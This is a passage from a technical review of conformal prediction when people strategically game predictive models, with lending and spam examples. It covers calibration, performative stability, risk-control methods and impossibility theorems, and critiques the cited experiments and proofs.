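| Spam | 15% | 40% | 91% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| Online shoppers | 44% | 64% | 89% | 89% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
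| Credit default | 77% | 75% | 90% | 90% | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Bank marketing | 52% | 73% | 90% | 90% | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Census income | 37% | 60% | 89% | 90% | 1.65 | 0.99 |
| News shares | 6% | 6% | 90% | 89% | 131,332 | 75,251 |
| Wine quality | 49% | 61% | 90% | 90% | 1.63 | 1.86 |
| Worker productivity | 38% | 45% | 91% | 91% | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Random search gave similar results. Across both kinds of alteration, strategic calibration had 87% to 92% coverage, while ordinary calibration had 6% to 78%.

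Strategic calibration came close to 90% coverage, as expected, because the test used the same set D as the calibration and the theorem guarantees that coverage on average. This result mainly confirms that the program works. The lowest result, 87% for spam under random search, is compatible with the guarantee because coverage varies from one calibration set to another. The experiment is more informative about how far ordinary calibration fell short and how much larger the prediction sets had to become.

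Retraining alone raised ordinary coverage by about 20 percentage points or more in five of the nine tasks, but never to 90%. It made no difference for news shares and slightly lowered coverage for credit default. Retraining helped most when combined with strategic calibration, where it reduced the added size in every task except wine quality. Under random search, it reduced the added size for wine quality too, from 1.57 to 1.08 rating points.

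### What the added size means

The spam task has only two labels. The average number of labels in a set can't be lower than the coverage, so ordinary sets with 90% coverage on unaltered messages contain at least 0.9 labels on average. Adding the increase of 1.06 gives at least 1.96 out of a possible 2, so nearly every message gets both labels, which is uninformative. With the retrained model, the increase is 0.38, so many sets still contain a single label.

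The intervals for numeric predictions also grew substantially. Productivity runs from roughly 0 to 1, so an increase of 0.48 is about half the scale. For news, the intervals grew by more than 131,000 shares, although most articles get only a few thousand. At the other extreme, the shoppers task needed only 0.14 extra labels.

These sizes are only a rough guide, because the formula that Csillag and colleagues give for the column contains only the ordinary set, not the difference between the two sets. They also cannot apply to the sets that successful manipulators receive. In about 45% of cases in the shoppers task, strategic calibration restores a true label that an alteration had removed. Under those alterations, this alone would add at least 0.45 labels per case, more than three times the reported increase.

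The census increase of 1.65 is too large for a task with two labels. Ordinary sets contained the true label under every alteration in 37% of cases, so they had at least 0.37 labels on average and could grow by at most 1.63. The reported increase under random search is even larger, at 1.74. The cause may be that labels end with a full stop in one of the dataset's two files but not in the other, so a program can easily read two labels as four.

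### How harsh the test is

The ordinary coverage of 57% for the dropout data counts a student as missed if any alteration in D removes the true label from the prediction set, including alterations the student would never choose. The other 43% is therefore not an estimate of how many real students would get a wrong prediction set. In the utility-minus-cost tests, the true label must stay in the set at all three levels of effort, including the one with costs cut to a fifth. In the random-search tests, it must also stay in the set at every intermediate step. Real people present one set of features, and many would make no effort to alter them.

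The 15% coverage reported for the spam dataset is also too low to result from senders trying to get past the filter. About 60% of the messages are legitimate. Altering one of these to lower its predicted probability of spam also lowers the score of "not spam", so the true label stays in the prediction set if it was there before. Ordinary calibration misses only about 10% of unaltered messages, so at least half of all messages should be legitimate ones that keep their true label under every such alteration. The simulated alterations must have made many legitimate messages look like spam, which no sender would want.

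The search procedure is a likely cause. For the experiments, Csillag and colleagues list only the two random changes per step, without the option of doing nothing. If both changes leave the simulated sender worse off, it has to accept the better one. The utility-minus-cost alterations also relied on a random search, which may not find anything as good as the starting point. Most word frequencies in a real email are zero, and changing them at random may well lead the model to classify the email as spam.

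The method is still valid, because it covers any alterations in D, sensible or not. But the comparison between 91% and 15% probably overstates the damage that real spammers would do, and the near-vacuous sets overstate how large sets must be to protect against them. A search that includes the current features among the candidates would give a fairer test and probably smaller sets.

Csillag and colleagues simulated all of the manipulation, choosing the simulated people's motives, costs and search methods. They mention no restriction on which features could change, so a simulated person might alter their age as easily as their bank balance. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that ordinary calibration is fragile under this kind of change, but little evidence of how often such changes happen.

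### Wrong effort and wrong behaviour

In two further experiments, the alterations at test time differed from those in the calibration. In the first, Csillag and colleagues calibrated for a certain number of random-search steps and then let people take more or fewer.

When people made less effort than expected, coverage held, as the theorem implies, because every alteration they used was already in D. The only downside is that the sets are larger than necessary. When people made more effort than expected, coverage generally fell below the target, unless the calibration already included enough steps that further effort made little difference. The test was stricter than the convergence result requires, because the true label had to stay in the set at every step, not just the last.

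Retraining the model made coverage depend less on the number of steps, both in calibration and at test time. An analyst who is unsure how hard people will try to manipulate their features therefore has good reason to retrain the model as well as include many steps in D.

The second experiment changed the behaviour by adding random noise to the features after each simulated alteration. Coverage stayed close to the target when the noise was small, as the misspecification bound suggests, but the guarantee no longer held when the noise was large.

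This time the retrained model did worse than the plain one. Csillag and colleagues conclude that retraining makes it more important to specify the alterations correctly. This may be because the retrained model has adapted to one way of manipulating features. It needs a smaller safety margin against that behaviour, and the smaller margin leaves less protection when people do something else.

Random noise is also a milder error than a new form of manipulation, because noise moves features in every direction, while people who have found a weakness in the model change features in the direction that benefits them. Neither experiment tests what happens when people find a weakness that the simulation missed.

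Such errors can be expected in practice. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that models of strategic behaviour usually assume people know the classifier exactly. The paper studies people who know only that the classifier is one of several and who are willing to make the effort needed to guarantee acceptance. They have to satisfy every classifier on their list, including the real one, so they may change their features more than a fully informed person would. A set D that contains only best responses to the real model may not cover these larger changes.

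The right D can also change over time. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) argues that a classifier designed to curb gaming can affect future manipulation costs. For instance, if a lender stops using one easily inflated feature, applicants may put more effort into finding easier ways to inflate another. Cost estimates that were accurate at launch may then be wrong a year later.

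### Evidence from other studies

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication or real-world application of Strategic Conformal Prediction. Li and colleagues cite it as related work and test their own method on credit default.

The closest thing to outside evidence is a simulation by Mahrous and Di Pietro, which applied increasingly strong manipulation to real credit data from a Kaggle competition. They calibrated ordinary conformal prediction on data from before the manipulation. As the manipulation grew stronger, its coverage fell well below the 90% target, while its intervals stayed about the same length. This supports the finding that ordinary calibration fails, with a different dataset and a different model of behaviour. Their own method kept coverage close to 90% with much wider intervals, but they did not compare it with Strategic Conformal Prediction,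 so it is unclear which would need wider intervals for the same coverage.

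## Recalibrating on data collected after deployment

Strategic Conformal Prediction requires the lender to guess how applicants will behave. A lender who can wait could instead deploy the model, let applicants respond, and calibrate on the features they then present and the outcomes that follow.

In the notation of *Performative Prediction* (2020), a distribution map D assigns to each predictor f the joint distribution D(f) of presented features and labels that arises once f is in use.

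### What fresh calibration secures

Suppose the lender fixes f, deploys it, collects m labelled cases from D(f) and takes the k-th smallest of their scores as the threshold. New applicants also respond to f, so they come from D(f) too. The rank argument applies unchanged, and coverage is at least 1 − α however strongly people respond. This guarantee also allows for changes in the label, unlike the one in Strategic Conformal Prediction, because the fresh outcomes reflect those changes.

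Some of the guarantee's conditions are hard to meet in lending. The lender must fix the predictor f before drawing the calibration cases. Applicants must have finished adjusting to it, since those still learning what the model rewards will differ from those who apply a year later. They must also respond only to the predictor and not to the threshold, because calibration changes the threshold.

Recalibration also requires labels, and a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan. A calibration sample of borrowers therefore ensures coverage for approved applicants but not for everyone who applies. Outcomes can also take years to arrive. Until they do, the lender needs another threshold, and calibrating against the worst plausible manipulation is a natural way to set it.

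The analyst does not need new labels if they know exactly how the model changes the features. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies engineers who train a model on measured proteins and use it to propose new ones. The engineers wrote the design procedure, so they can often compute how many times more likely it is to produce a given protein than the original sampling was. Weighting the measured proteins by this ratio restores coverage, as long as the relation between a protein's sequence and its properties stays the same.

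The relationship between features and outcomes stays the same for proteins because nature determines it, but gaming changes it. An applicant who has manipulated a debt ratio to look better is a worse risk than one who had that ratio all along, so the same presented features now go with a different chance of default.

### Sensitivity and equilibrium

A lender will eventually retrain its predictor on the new data. The new predictor changes people's behaviour again, so the lender has to recalibrate. This cycle may or may not converge.

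Suppose a lender predicts the share θ of borrowers who will default. A higher prediction leads the lender to charge more interest, which causes more borrowers to default. Let the actual share be 0.06 + 0.4θ. If the lender predicts 20%, then 14% default. Retraining on that result lowers the prediction to 14%, and 11.6% default. The next round gives 10.6%, and further rounds approach 10%. At 10%, the prediction equals the resulting default rate, so retraining no longer changes it.

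A predictor with this property is performatively stable, meaning it minimises risk on the distribution that its own deployment induces. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes it as an equilibrium at which the decision-maker has no incentive to select another model. This holds only if the decision-maker takes the current data as given. A lender who predicted no defaults would charge less, and only 6% of borrowers would default. The average squared error would be 0.06, compared with 0.09 at the equilibrium. More generally, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that stable models need not be optimal, and vice versa.

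How far the data move when the predictor changes is the sensitivity, L. It is a number such that for any two predictors f and g,

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · d(f, g),

where d is some measure of the distance between predictors. For a yes-or-no outcome, total variation is just the difference between the two shares, so L is 0.4 in the example above.

Mahrous and Di Pietro illustrate L with a bank that lends to everyone whose credit rating is at or above a cut-off. Getting a loan changes a person's probability of repaying by a fixed amount, up or down. Ratings themselves do not change, so moving the cut-off affects only the people whose ratings lie between the old cut-off and the new one. The data therefore move by the effect of a loan times the share of applicants in between, which gives

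L = effect of a loan × highest density of applicants.

If a loan changes the repayment probability by 0.1 and the density is at most 3 on a scale from 0 to 1, then L = 0.3. Moving the cut-off by 0.05 changes the decision for at most 15% of applicants and shifts the distribution by at most 0.015. (The model assigns a repayment outcome to rejected applicants too, so "repayment" has to mean something like keeping up with other bills.)

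L depends on the units of the ratings. If the same ratings ran from 0 to 100, the density would be a hundredth as large and L would be 0.003, although the applicants would behave as before. An L below 1 therefore means little unless we know how d measures distance.

### The transfer theorem

Retraining on finite data never reaches the equilibrium exactly. Mahrous and Di Pietro show what this costs. Let f\* be the stable predictor and f̂ a predictor at a distance of at most ε from it. Calibrate f̂ on a fresh sample from D(f̂). Then

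coverage under D(f\*) ≥ 1 − α − Lε.

The proof has two steps. Fresh calibration gives coverage of at least 1 − α under D(f̂). Moving from D(f̂) to D(f\*) lowers coverage by at most the total variation distance between them, as the first section showed, and that distance is at most Lε. With L = 0.4, ε = 0.05 and a 90% target, coverage at equilibrium is at least 88%. Mahrous and Di Pietro state the theorem for L below 1, but the proof does not use that condition. The bound does not depend on the choice of units, because any change of scale that shrinks L enlarges ε by the same factor.

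However, the theorem covers prediction sets computed with f̂ for people who are responding to f\*. This combination is odd, because people respond to f̂ as long as the lender keeps using it, and coverage is then the full 1 − α. The theorem's guarantee is lower by Lε to allow for a move to equilibrium that may never happen.

The lemma behind the theorem also applies when the lender replaces predictor g with h and has no outcomes under h yet. If the lender uses h to recompute the scores of the old calibration cases, and those cases were not used to train h, coverage is at least 1 − α − L · d(g, h). Close to equilibrium, successive predictors barely differ, so old calibration data stay almost valid. With L = 0.4 and d(g, h) = 0.02, for example, the bound is only 0.008 below 1 − α. This is a good reason to want the system to converge, even though coverage under the current predictor does not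 require it.

### Two ways to retrain

Mahrous and Di Pietro give two algorithms for approaching equilibrium. Both divide a budget of n cases into equal batches, deploy a new predictor for each batch, and reserve the last batch for calibration.

The model-free algorithm chooses from a finite list of predictors. In each round it deploys the current predictor, collects a batch of cases, and switches to the predictor with the lowest average loss on that batch. With n cases in total, it runs log n / log(1/L) rounds, rounded up, which is enough to shrink the initial error by a factor of n if each round multiplies the error by L. For n = 10,000 and L = 0.5, that means 14 rounds of retraining and batches of 666 cases.

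The analysis assumes that L is below 1, that a stable predictor exists, and that predictors far from the best one have clearly higher losses, but these assumptions do not ensure that retraining converges. Suppose a lender has three rules: predict "repay" for everybody, predict "default" for everybody, or send every case to a reviewer, where each review counts as 0.45 of an error. 60% of borrowers default under the "repay" rule, 40% under the "default" rule, and 50% with reviewers.

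If any two rules are 1 apart, L is only 0.2. Using reviewers is stable, since either prediction would be wrong half the time. But a lender who starts with "repay" sees 60% default and switches to "default", then sees 40% default and switches back, and never reaches the stable rule. According to the proof, the excess loss falls by at least a constant amount per round when the predictor is far from equilibrium, but that does not happen here. *Performative Prediction* contains a similar example, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever because no stable predictor exists.

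The parametric algorithm is better supported. It applies to predictors described by a list of numbers, such as the coefficients of a regression. The loss function must curve upwards by at least γ in every direction, so that the data determine a single best predictor, and its slope must change at a rate of at most β. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to equilibrium by at most Lβ/γ, which has to be below 1. In the default-share example with squared loss, β equals γ and the factor is 0.4, as seen in the sequence of predictions. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeated retraining has no convergence guarantee if any of these conditions fails.

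The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Retrain for B rounds, each time on a batch collected under the latest predictor, until the influence of the starting point has faded.
2. Retrain for K more rounds in the same way, and average the K predictors to reduce the noise from sampling.
3. Deploy the average, collect one more batch, and calibrate on it.

Averaging from the start would keep too much of the initial predictor in the result. With 10,000 cases and a factor of 0.5, the formula in the proof gives B = K = 14, so there are 29 batches of 344.

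The proof uses a factor, Lβ/γ, that needs an adjustment. It comes from *Performative Prediction*, which measures shifts by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Mahrous and Di Pietro instead use an L based on total variation. But a 1% shift in total variation could move 1% of incomes by a million dollars, which would greatly affect a regression. The step works if the data have a limited range and the factor accounts for that range.

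Time is the bigger obstacle for a lender. If it takes two years to learn whether a loan goes bad, 29 batches take 58 years. Far fewer rounds may be enough. If each round halves the remaining distance, five rounds remove 97% of the initial distance. Calibrating on fresh data works for any predictor, so the lender can stop retraining after any round and still get valid prediction sets.

### What the experiments test

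The parametric algorithm kept coverage close to 90% in Mahrous and Di Pietro's credit simulation, described in the previous section. It retrained the model and calibrated on fresh data, while the ordinary method did neither. By the argument above, fresh calibration alone should have restored coverage. Testing a third method, which recalibrated the original model on fresh data without retraining it, would have shown whether retraining had any further benefit, such as narrower intervals.

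Mahrous and Di Pietro also checked the Lε prediction in a simple model without features. The label follows a normal distribution with mean 0.3 + Lθ and standard deviation 1, where θ is the predicted value. The score is the absolute error. They deployed predictors at various distances ε from equilibrium, calibrated each on 2,000 cases and measured coverage at equilibrium. For Lε up to 0.3, coverage stayed above the bound, and the curves for five values of L lay within 0.03 of each other. They conclude that for small errors the loss of coverage depends mainly on the product Lε.

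The bound holds up, but the conclusion about the product does not. A spread of 0.03 is about as large as the losses themselves. The model is simple enough to calculate coverage directly:

| L | ε | Lε | Lowest coverage the bound allows | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | 70% | 86.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 72% | 89.3% |

The product is nearly the same in both rows, but the loss of coverage is about six times as large in the first. When the predictor is almost right, a small shift in the labels pushes some cases out at one end of the interval and brings nearly as many in at the other. A predictor that is far off has most of its misses at one end, so the shift pushes cases out there and brings few in at the other end to offset them.

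### When people respond to the threshold

Recalibration loses its guarantee if people respond to the threshold, because each new threshold changes the data the lender used to compute it. In the example with nine applicants, recalibrating from 0.45 to 0.46 achieved nothing. If the lender keeps recalibrating and the defaulters keep moving just above each new threshold, the threshold rises in steps of 0.01 to 0.65. Only applicant 9 can then exceed it, so the others return to their original features, the eighth smallest score is 0.45 again, and the cycle repeats.

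Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, found a milder form of this in simulated traffic. A vehicle used conformal prediction to decide how much distance to keep from other vehicles. This changed how they drove, which changed the errors in its forecasts. Binny and Dixit recalibrated after each round of driving but moved only 80% or 90% of the way to the new threshold. They prove that the process converges if the response is weak enough that a change in the threshold leads to a smaller change in the next one.

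With three vehicles that all kept such distances, calibrating once left 40.4% of positions outside the thresholds, against a target of 10%. Four rounds of recalibration reduced this to 11.0%, or to 7.1% when Binny and Dixit also retrained the forecasts. But when they ran the version without retraining for more rounds, the thresholds started to change again, so stopping after four rounds was partly luck.

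Li and colleagues presented a more cautious method, Performative Risk Control, at NeurIPS 2025. It starts from a threshold high enough to be safe, such as one that gives everyone a set containing every possible label, and lowers it in steps small enough that people's response cannot push the risk above the permitted level α. The risk is the average of a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, the risk is the miscoverage rate.

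In each round, the lender collects n cases under the current threshold t₀ and considers lower thresholds t. The next threshold is the lowest t for which

average loss at t on the collected cases + c + τ(t₀ − t) ≤ α.

The margin c allows for sampling error, and the last term allows for the change in behaviour when the threshold moves from t₀ to t. Suppose the current threshold t₀ is 0.80, α is 0.10, c is 0.02 and τ is 0.5. If a threshold of 0.75 would have missed 4% of the collected cases, the total is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.025 = 0.085, which is below α. If 0.70 would have missed 6%, the total is 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.13, which is above α. The next threshold therefore lies between 0.70 and 0.75. The process ends when a step is smaller than a preset minimum.

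The method assumes that behaviour changes gradually, meaning that a change in the threshold moves the distribution of losses by at most κ times that change in Wasserstein distance. It also requires τ to be at least κ. Each step is then safe because the risk of the new threshold, once people have responded to it, is at most its risk on the old population plus κ(t₀ − t), which the lender has already allowed for.

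Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the procedure deploys has a risk of at most α, and the final threshold's risk is within a chosen tolerance of α. If the sample is too small for this tolerance, the procedure returns the starting threshold, which is safe but useless.

Mahrous and Di Pietro object that controlling a risk does not in general imply coverage. It does when the loss is miscoverage, which Li and colleagues list among their examples. A technical gap remains because the theorem requires a loss that changes continuously with the threshold, while miscoverage jumps from 1 to 0. Li and colleagues replace the jump with a steep ramp in their experiment and say the theory extends easily to jumps.

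### The credit-default experiment

The experiment used the same Kaggle credit data as Mahrous and Di Pietro's. A logistic regression predicted each applicant's probability of serious delinquency. The lender approved applicants automatically if this probability was low enough and sent the rest to human reviewers. The loss counted automatic approvals of people who later became delinquent. Applicants who could get automatic approval by lowering their predicted probability by 0.3 did so, and the others changed nothing.

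As in the bank example above, sensitivity depended on how many people were near the cut-off. Delinquent borrowers made up 43.2% of the sample, and the density of their predicted probabilities was at most 3.20, so κ was at most 0.432 × 3.20 = 1.38. Li and colleagues allowed a risk of 0.30, with a tolerance of 0.082 and a 10% chance of failure, and collected 2,000 cases per round.

The final risk almost always lay between 0.218 and 0.30, both with τ = 2, which the theorem requires, and with τ = 1, which is below the bound on κ. The failure rate exceeded 10% only when τ fell below some value under 0.5. The theoretical margin was therefore several times larger than necessary in this simulation, and a larger margin means smaller steps and more rounds.

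The risk limit of 0.30 was lenient. Approving every applicant would have given a risk of 0.432, so the lender could still automatically approve about 69% of the future delinquents. Li and colleagues balanced the classes because delinquency is rare in the full data, where the average loss would have been close to zero anyway. For such data, they offer a version that controls the average of the worst 10% of losses. This version needed 10,000 cases per round and a tolerance of 0.12 around a limit of 0.25.

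In practice the lender does not know κ, and data collected at high thresholds may not show how people respond to lower ones. Li and colleagues suggest estimating κ from knowledge of the problem. Some labels are also missing. To evaluate a lower threshold, the lender must know whether applicants who currently go to a reviewer would have repaid, including those the reviewer rejects. Finally, the method can only lower the threshold, so it cannot raise it again if the economy worsens after the last step.

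### Adjusting after every outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced, moves the threshold in both directions and makes no assumption about how the data change. Cases arrive one at a time, and the true label becomes known before the next prediction. For case i, the method computes the prediction set as usual but with a working miscoverage level αᵢ in place of α. It then updates

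αᵢ₊₁ = αᵢ + η(α − errᵢ),

where errᵢ is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 if it did not, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005. The level therefore stays where it is on balance when there are nine hits for every miss.

This simple rule keeps the long-run miss rate close to α for any sequence of data. If the working level falls below 0, the method returns every label, so it cannot miss and the level rises again. Above 1 it returns the empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore never leaves the range from −η to 1 + η. But its total change over T cases is η times the sum of all the differences α − errᵢ. Since the total change is limited, the average difference must shrink as T grows:

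|miss rate over T cases − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (Tη).

With the values above and a starting level of 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. The miss rate is therefore at most 11.8% after 10,000 cases, but it could still be 28% after 1,000. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes set sizes fluctuate more.

The proof requires no assumption about where the data come from, so the guarantee holds even if every applicant knows the current threshold and tries to beat it. It can hold this broadly because it is weak. Returning every label nine times out of ten and the empty set the tenth time would also satisfy it. It gives no assurance for any particular applicant or month, and the misses could all fall on defaulters who game the model. A lender could address the last problem by running the rule separately for each label, giving each its own working level that changes only when a case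 with that label arrives. The same proof then applies to defaulters as a separate group.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, where the true value becomes known within a day. They tested twelve stocks and show results for four, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range around 90% that chance would produce, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They report that the method also did well on the other eight.

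For shorter periods, Gibbs and Candès needed three further assumptions to bound the error on most time steps: the size of the shift is known, the data follow a hidden Markov model (in which an unobserved state drives the observations), and the prediction model stays fixed. The follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), notes that none of these can reasonably be expected to hold in practice. It proves a similar bound without them for a version of the method that adapts to the size of the shift.

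Lenders rarely get feedback as quickly as stock traders. If outcomes arrive two years late, the rule adjusts today's threshold based on how applicants behaved two years ago, and applicants may since have found a new way to manipulate their features.

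## How strong a response rules out useful prediction sets

Calibrating on fresh data guarantees coverage under the current predictor, however strongly people respond to it. Coverage at the equilibrium is harder to guarantee, because the lender must know where retraining will end before getting there. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove in their first theorem that if the sensitivity L is 1 or more, no procedure using a finite number of cases can guarantee, in every environment with a stable predictor, both 1 − α coverage at equilibrium and sets that are not always vacuous. They prove in their second that if L is below 1, coverage at equilibrium takes more data the closer L is to 1.

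The mechanism behind both proofs is real, but Mahrous and Di Pietro's definition of an informative procedure is too weak to support the theorems.

### Two environments that look alike

Suppose there are no features, so the lender predicts the same probability of default θ for everyone. In one environment, slightly more borrowers default than the lender predicts. In the other, slightly fewer do:

share of defaults = min(θ + u, 1 − u) or max(θ − u, u).

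With u = 0.001, a prediction of 30% leads to 30.1% defaults in the first environment and 29.9% in the second. When the prediction rises, defaults rise by at most the same amount, so L is 1. But retraining raises the prediction by 0.1 percentage points per round in the first environment, until it reaches 99.9%, and lowers it to 0.1% in the second. The only non-vacuous set that meets a 90% coverage target is "default" at the first equilibrium and "repay" at the second.

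The lender therefore has to find out which environment it is in. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence one case gives, on average, for telling the two environments apart. It is at most 4u/(1 − u) per case, whatever the lender predicts, so n cases give at most about 4nu. If u = 1/(8n), the total is at most about 0.5, and a standard inequality limits the total variation distance between the datasets from the two environments to about 0.5. The probabilities of picking the wrong label in each environment must therefore add up to at least about one half, so a lender who always returns a single label will be wrong at least about a quarter of the time in one of them.

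More data do not help, because for every n there is a pair with a smaller u. The same pair proves the result for L > 1, since L is only an upper bound on the response.

### How feedback magnifies a small difference

Suppose L is below 1 and the share of defaults at prediction θ is a + Lθ in one environment and a + δ + Lθ in the other. The shares differ by δ at every prediction, but the equilibria, a/(1 − L) and (a + δ)/(1 − L), differ by δ/(1 − L).

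For example, with L = 0.9, a = 0.009 and δ = 0.002, the equilibrium default rate is 9% without δ and 11% with it. The extra 0.2 percentage points of defaults raise the retrained prediction by 0.2 points, which causes another 0.18 points of defaults, and so on until the total increase is 2 points. Coverage of the prediction set containing only "repay" therefore falls from 91% to 89%, which is below a 90% target.

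A sample of n cases is too small to reliably detect a difference much smaller than 1/√n, so the equilibrium remains uncertain by about 1/((1 − L)√n). Mahrous and Di Pietro conclude that, in the worst environment, average miscoverage at equilibrium exceeds α by at least this order. Keeping the excess below a fixed level requires a sample size that grows as 1/(1 − L)², which means 4 times as many cases at L = 0.5 as without feedback, and 100 times as many at L = 0.9.

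*Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy, 2022) independently supports this factor as a measure of how much less precisely the equilibrium can be located when people respond. The paper derives the best precision that any method can achieve as the sample grows. For a single predicted number with squared loss, its formula gives a variance of σ²/((1 − L)²n), where σ² is the variance of the label at equilibrium. In the earlier example where the default share was 0.06 + 0.4θ, 10,000 cases would locate the 10% equilibrium with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if borrowers did not respond.

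The known algorithms do not always achieve this rate. The parametric algorithm's guarantee replaces L with Lβ/γ, where β is at least as large as γ. With L = 0.5 and β/γ = 1.8, Lβ/γ is 0.9, so the guarantee requires 100 times as much data rather than 4 times. At the same L, there is no guarantee if β/γ is 2 or more. The model-free algorithm's sample requirement grows as 1/(1 − L)³, a factor of 1,000 at L = 0.9, because it divides the cases among more rounds as L approaches 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro leave open whether a better method could achieve the rate for finite lists of predictors.

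A stable predictor can also be hard to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies predictors with many parameters and measures sensitivity in Wasserstein distance. It shows that once Lβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable predictor is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. This holds even for squared loss and a linear response.

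### What the simulations measure

Mahrous and Di Pietro tested the sample-size law with normally distributed labels, values of L from 0 to 0.7 and samples of 50 to 100,000 cases. For each L, they recorded the smallest sample n\* with excess miscoverage below 0.02, and fitted

n\* ≈ 107/(1 − L)² + 97.

The fit is good (R² = 0.948), but its constant term makes the number of cases grow more slowly than 1/(1 − L)² alone would. The formula gives 204 cases at L = 0, 525 at L = 0.5 and 1,286 at L = 0.7, which are increases of 2.6 and 6.3 times rather than 4 and 11. At L = 0.9, which is outside the tested range, the formula would give about a 53-fold increase rather than the headline hundredfold.

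The result at L = 0 is odd because, without feedback, fresh calibration guarantees average coverage of at least 1 − α at any sample size, so the excess in the theorem should be zero. The simulation probably counted coverage above 1 − α as zero shortfall before averaging over calibration sets. If so, part of the increase with L may come from smaller calibration batches. With 1,000 cases, the algorithm's formula leaves 142 for calibration at L = 0.1 but only 24 at L = 0.7.

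Another simulation varied L from 0.7 to 1.2, with 300,000 cases and two environments similar to those above. As L approached 1, coverage stayed near 90% only because the procedure returned both labels increasingly often. Mahrous and Di Pietro say this illustrates the threshold at L = 1. But in the environment with more defaults, the equilibrium share of defaults is 0.05 + 0.01/(1 − L), which is 15% at L = 0.9 and 55% at L = 0.98. No single label covers 90% of cases at either value, so even a lender who knew the equilibrium exactly would have to return both.

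The simulation at L = 1 used the pair from the impossibility proof. With 5,000 or more cases, the procedure failed every time, almost always by returning both labels. This agrees with the theorem, but testing one algorithm cannot show that every algorithm fails.

### A random rule that meets both conditions

The rule from the first section ignores the data and returns every label with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. It has coverage of exactly 1 − α under any distribution, including every equilibrium, and is not always vacuous. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a version of this rule as a baseline, alternating full and empty sets on a fixed schedule.

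Mahrous and Di Pietro's conditions do not exclude the random rule. Their second theorem requires a procedure to return non-vacuous sets with probability at least r, and they say the bound is the same for any r above 0. In the appendix, they argue that, with only one feature value, this probability must be 0 or 1, and that the empty set is never valid. But their definitions average both coverage and informativeness over calibration samples. On average, the random rule has zero excess miscoverage and returns a non-vacuous set with probability α, so the bound fails for every r up to α.

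With two labels, the lender can return a single label, chosen by a coin flip, with probability 2α and both labels otherwise. A label chosen this way is wrong half the time, so miscoverage is again exactly α.

For r above 2α, the lower bound holds with two labels regardless of feedback. Suppose half of all borrowers default whatever the lender predicts. Any set that omits a label then misses at least half the time, so miscoverage is at least r/2. With α = 0.1 and r = 0.5, miscoverage exceeds α by at least 15 percentage points, even at L = 0 and with unlimited data. Since the worst-case excess does not shrink as n grows, no algorithm that meets the requirement in every environment can match the 1/((1 − L)√n) rate.

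The first theorem has the same problem. If coverage is an average, as is usual in conformal prediction, the random rule satisfies both conditions at every L. If every set the procedure returns must have 1 − α coverage, the random rule fails, but the example of borrowers who default half the time shows that the task is then impossible even at L = 0. Under either reading, whether the task is possible does not change at L = 1.

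The extension to more than two labels also fails as written. Mahrous and Di Pietro give the additional labels probability zero, but then a set containing only the two labels in use always covers the true label and is not vacuous. With ten labels and a 90% target, a set that leaves out one label at random also reaches the target without being vacuous.

A threshold at L = 1 does exist for a narrower question. Suppose the lender knows that a single label would cover 90% at equilibrium and needs to find out which one. If L is below 1, the lender can predict 50% and check whether more or fewer than half the borrowers default. The equilibrium is at least 40 points away from 50%, so the observed share must differ from 50% by at least 40(1 − L) points. This minimum difference equals two standard errors with about 25 cases at L = 0.5 and about 625 at L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, the pair of environments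 above shows that no sample size is enough in every case.

### What a value of L does and does not imply

A particular lender may still be able to form useful prediction sets when L is above 1, because the theorem concerns the worst environment with that L. Suppose predicting more defaults prompts the bank to help borrowers, so that the default share is 0.125 − 1.5θ, or zero if that is negative. L is 1.5, but the equilibrium is 5%, and a difference of δ between two such environments shrinks to δ/2.5 at equilibrium. L measures the size of the response but not its direction, and only self-fulfilling predictions magnify differences.

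L also depends on the predictor's units, as the previous section showed, so rescaling alone can move L from one side of 1 to the other. The value 1 has a natural meaning in the default-share examples because the prediction and the outcome are both shares of borrowers.

Under strategic manipulation, L may not be finite. Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that if each person's best response changes smoothly with the predictor, the rate of that change bounds L. This is true for Wasserstein distance, which *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) uses in its example of strategic classification with quadratic costs, but not for total variation. If all applicants have the same income, even a tiny change in how much they overstate it gives a total variation distance of 1.

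Hard cut-offs cause a similar problem. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, show that fully informed, rational people either keep their features unchanged or move exactly to the cut-off. If 10% of applicants end up at a credit score of exactly 620, even a small change to the cut-off shifts at least 10% of the distribution, so no finite L is large enough. Real responses may be less sharp. They point out that American credit scores in 2003 did not cluster at 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, and propose a model in which people respond to a slightly wrong version of the rule, which makes the overall response smooth.

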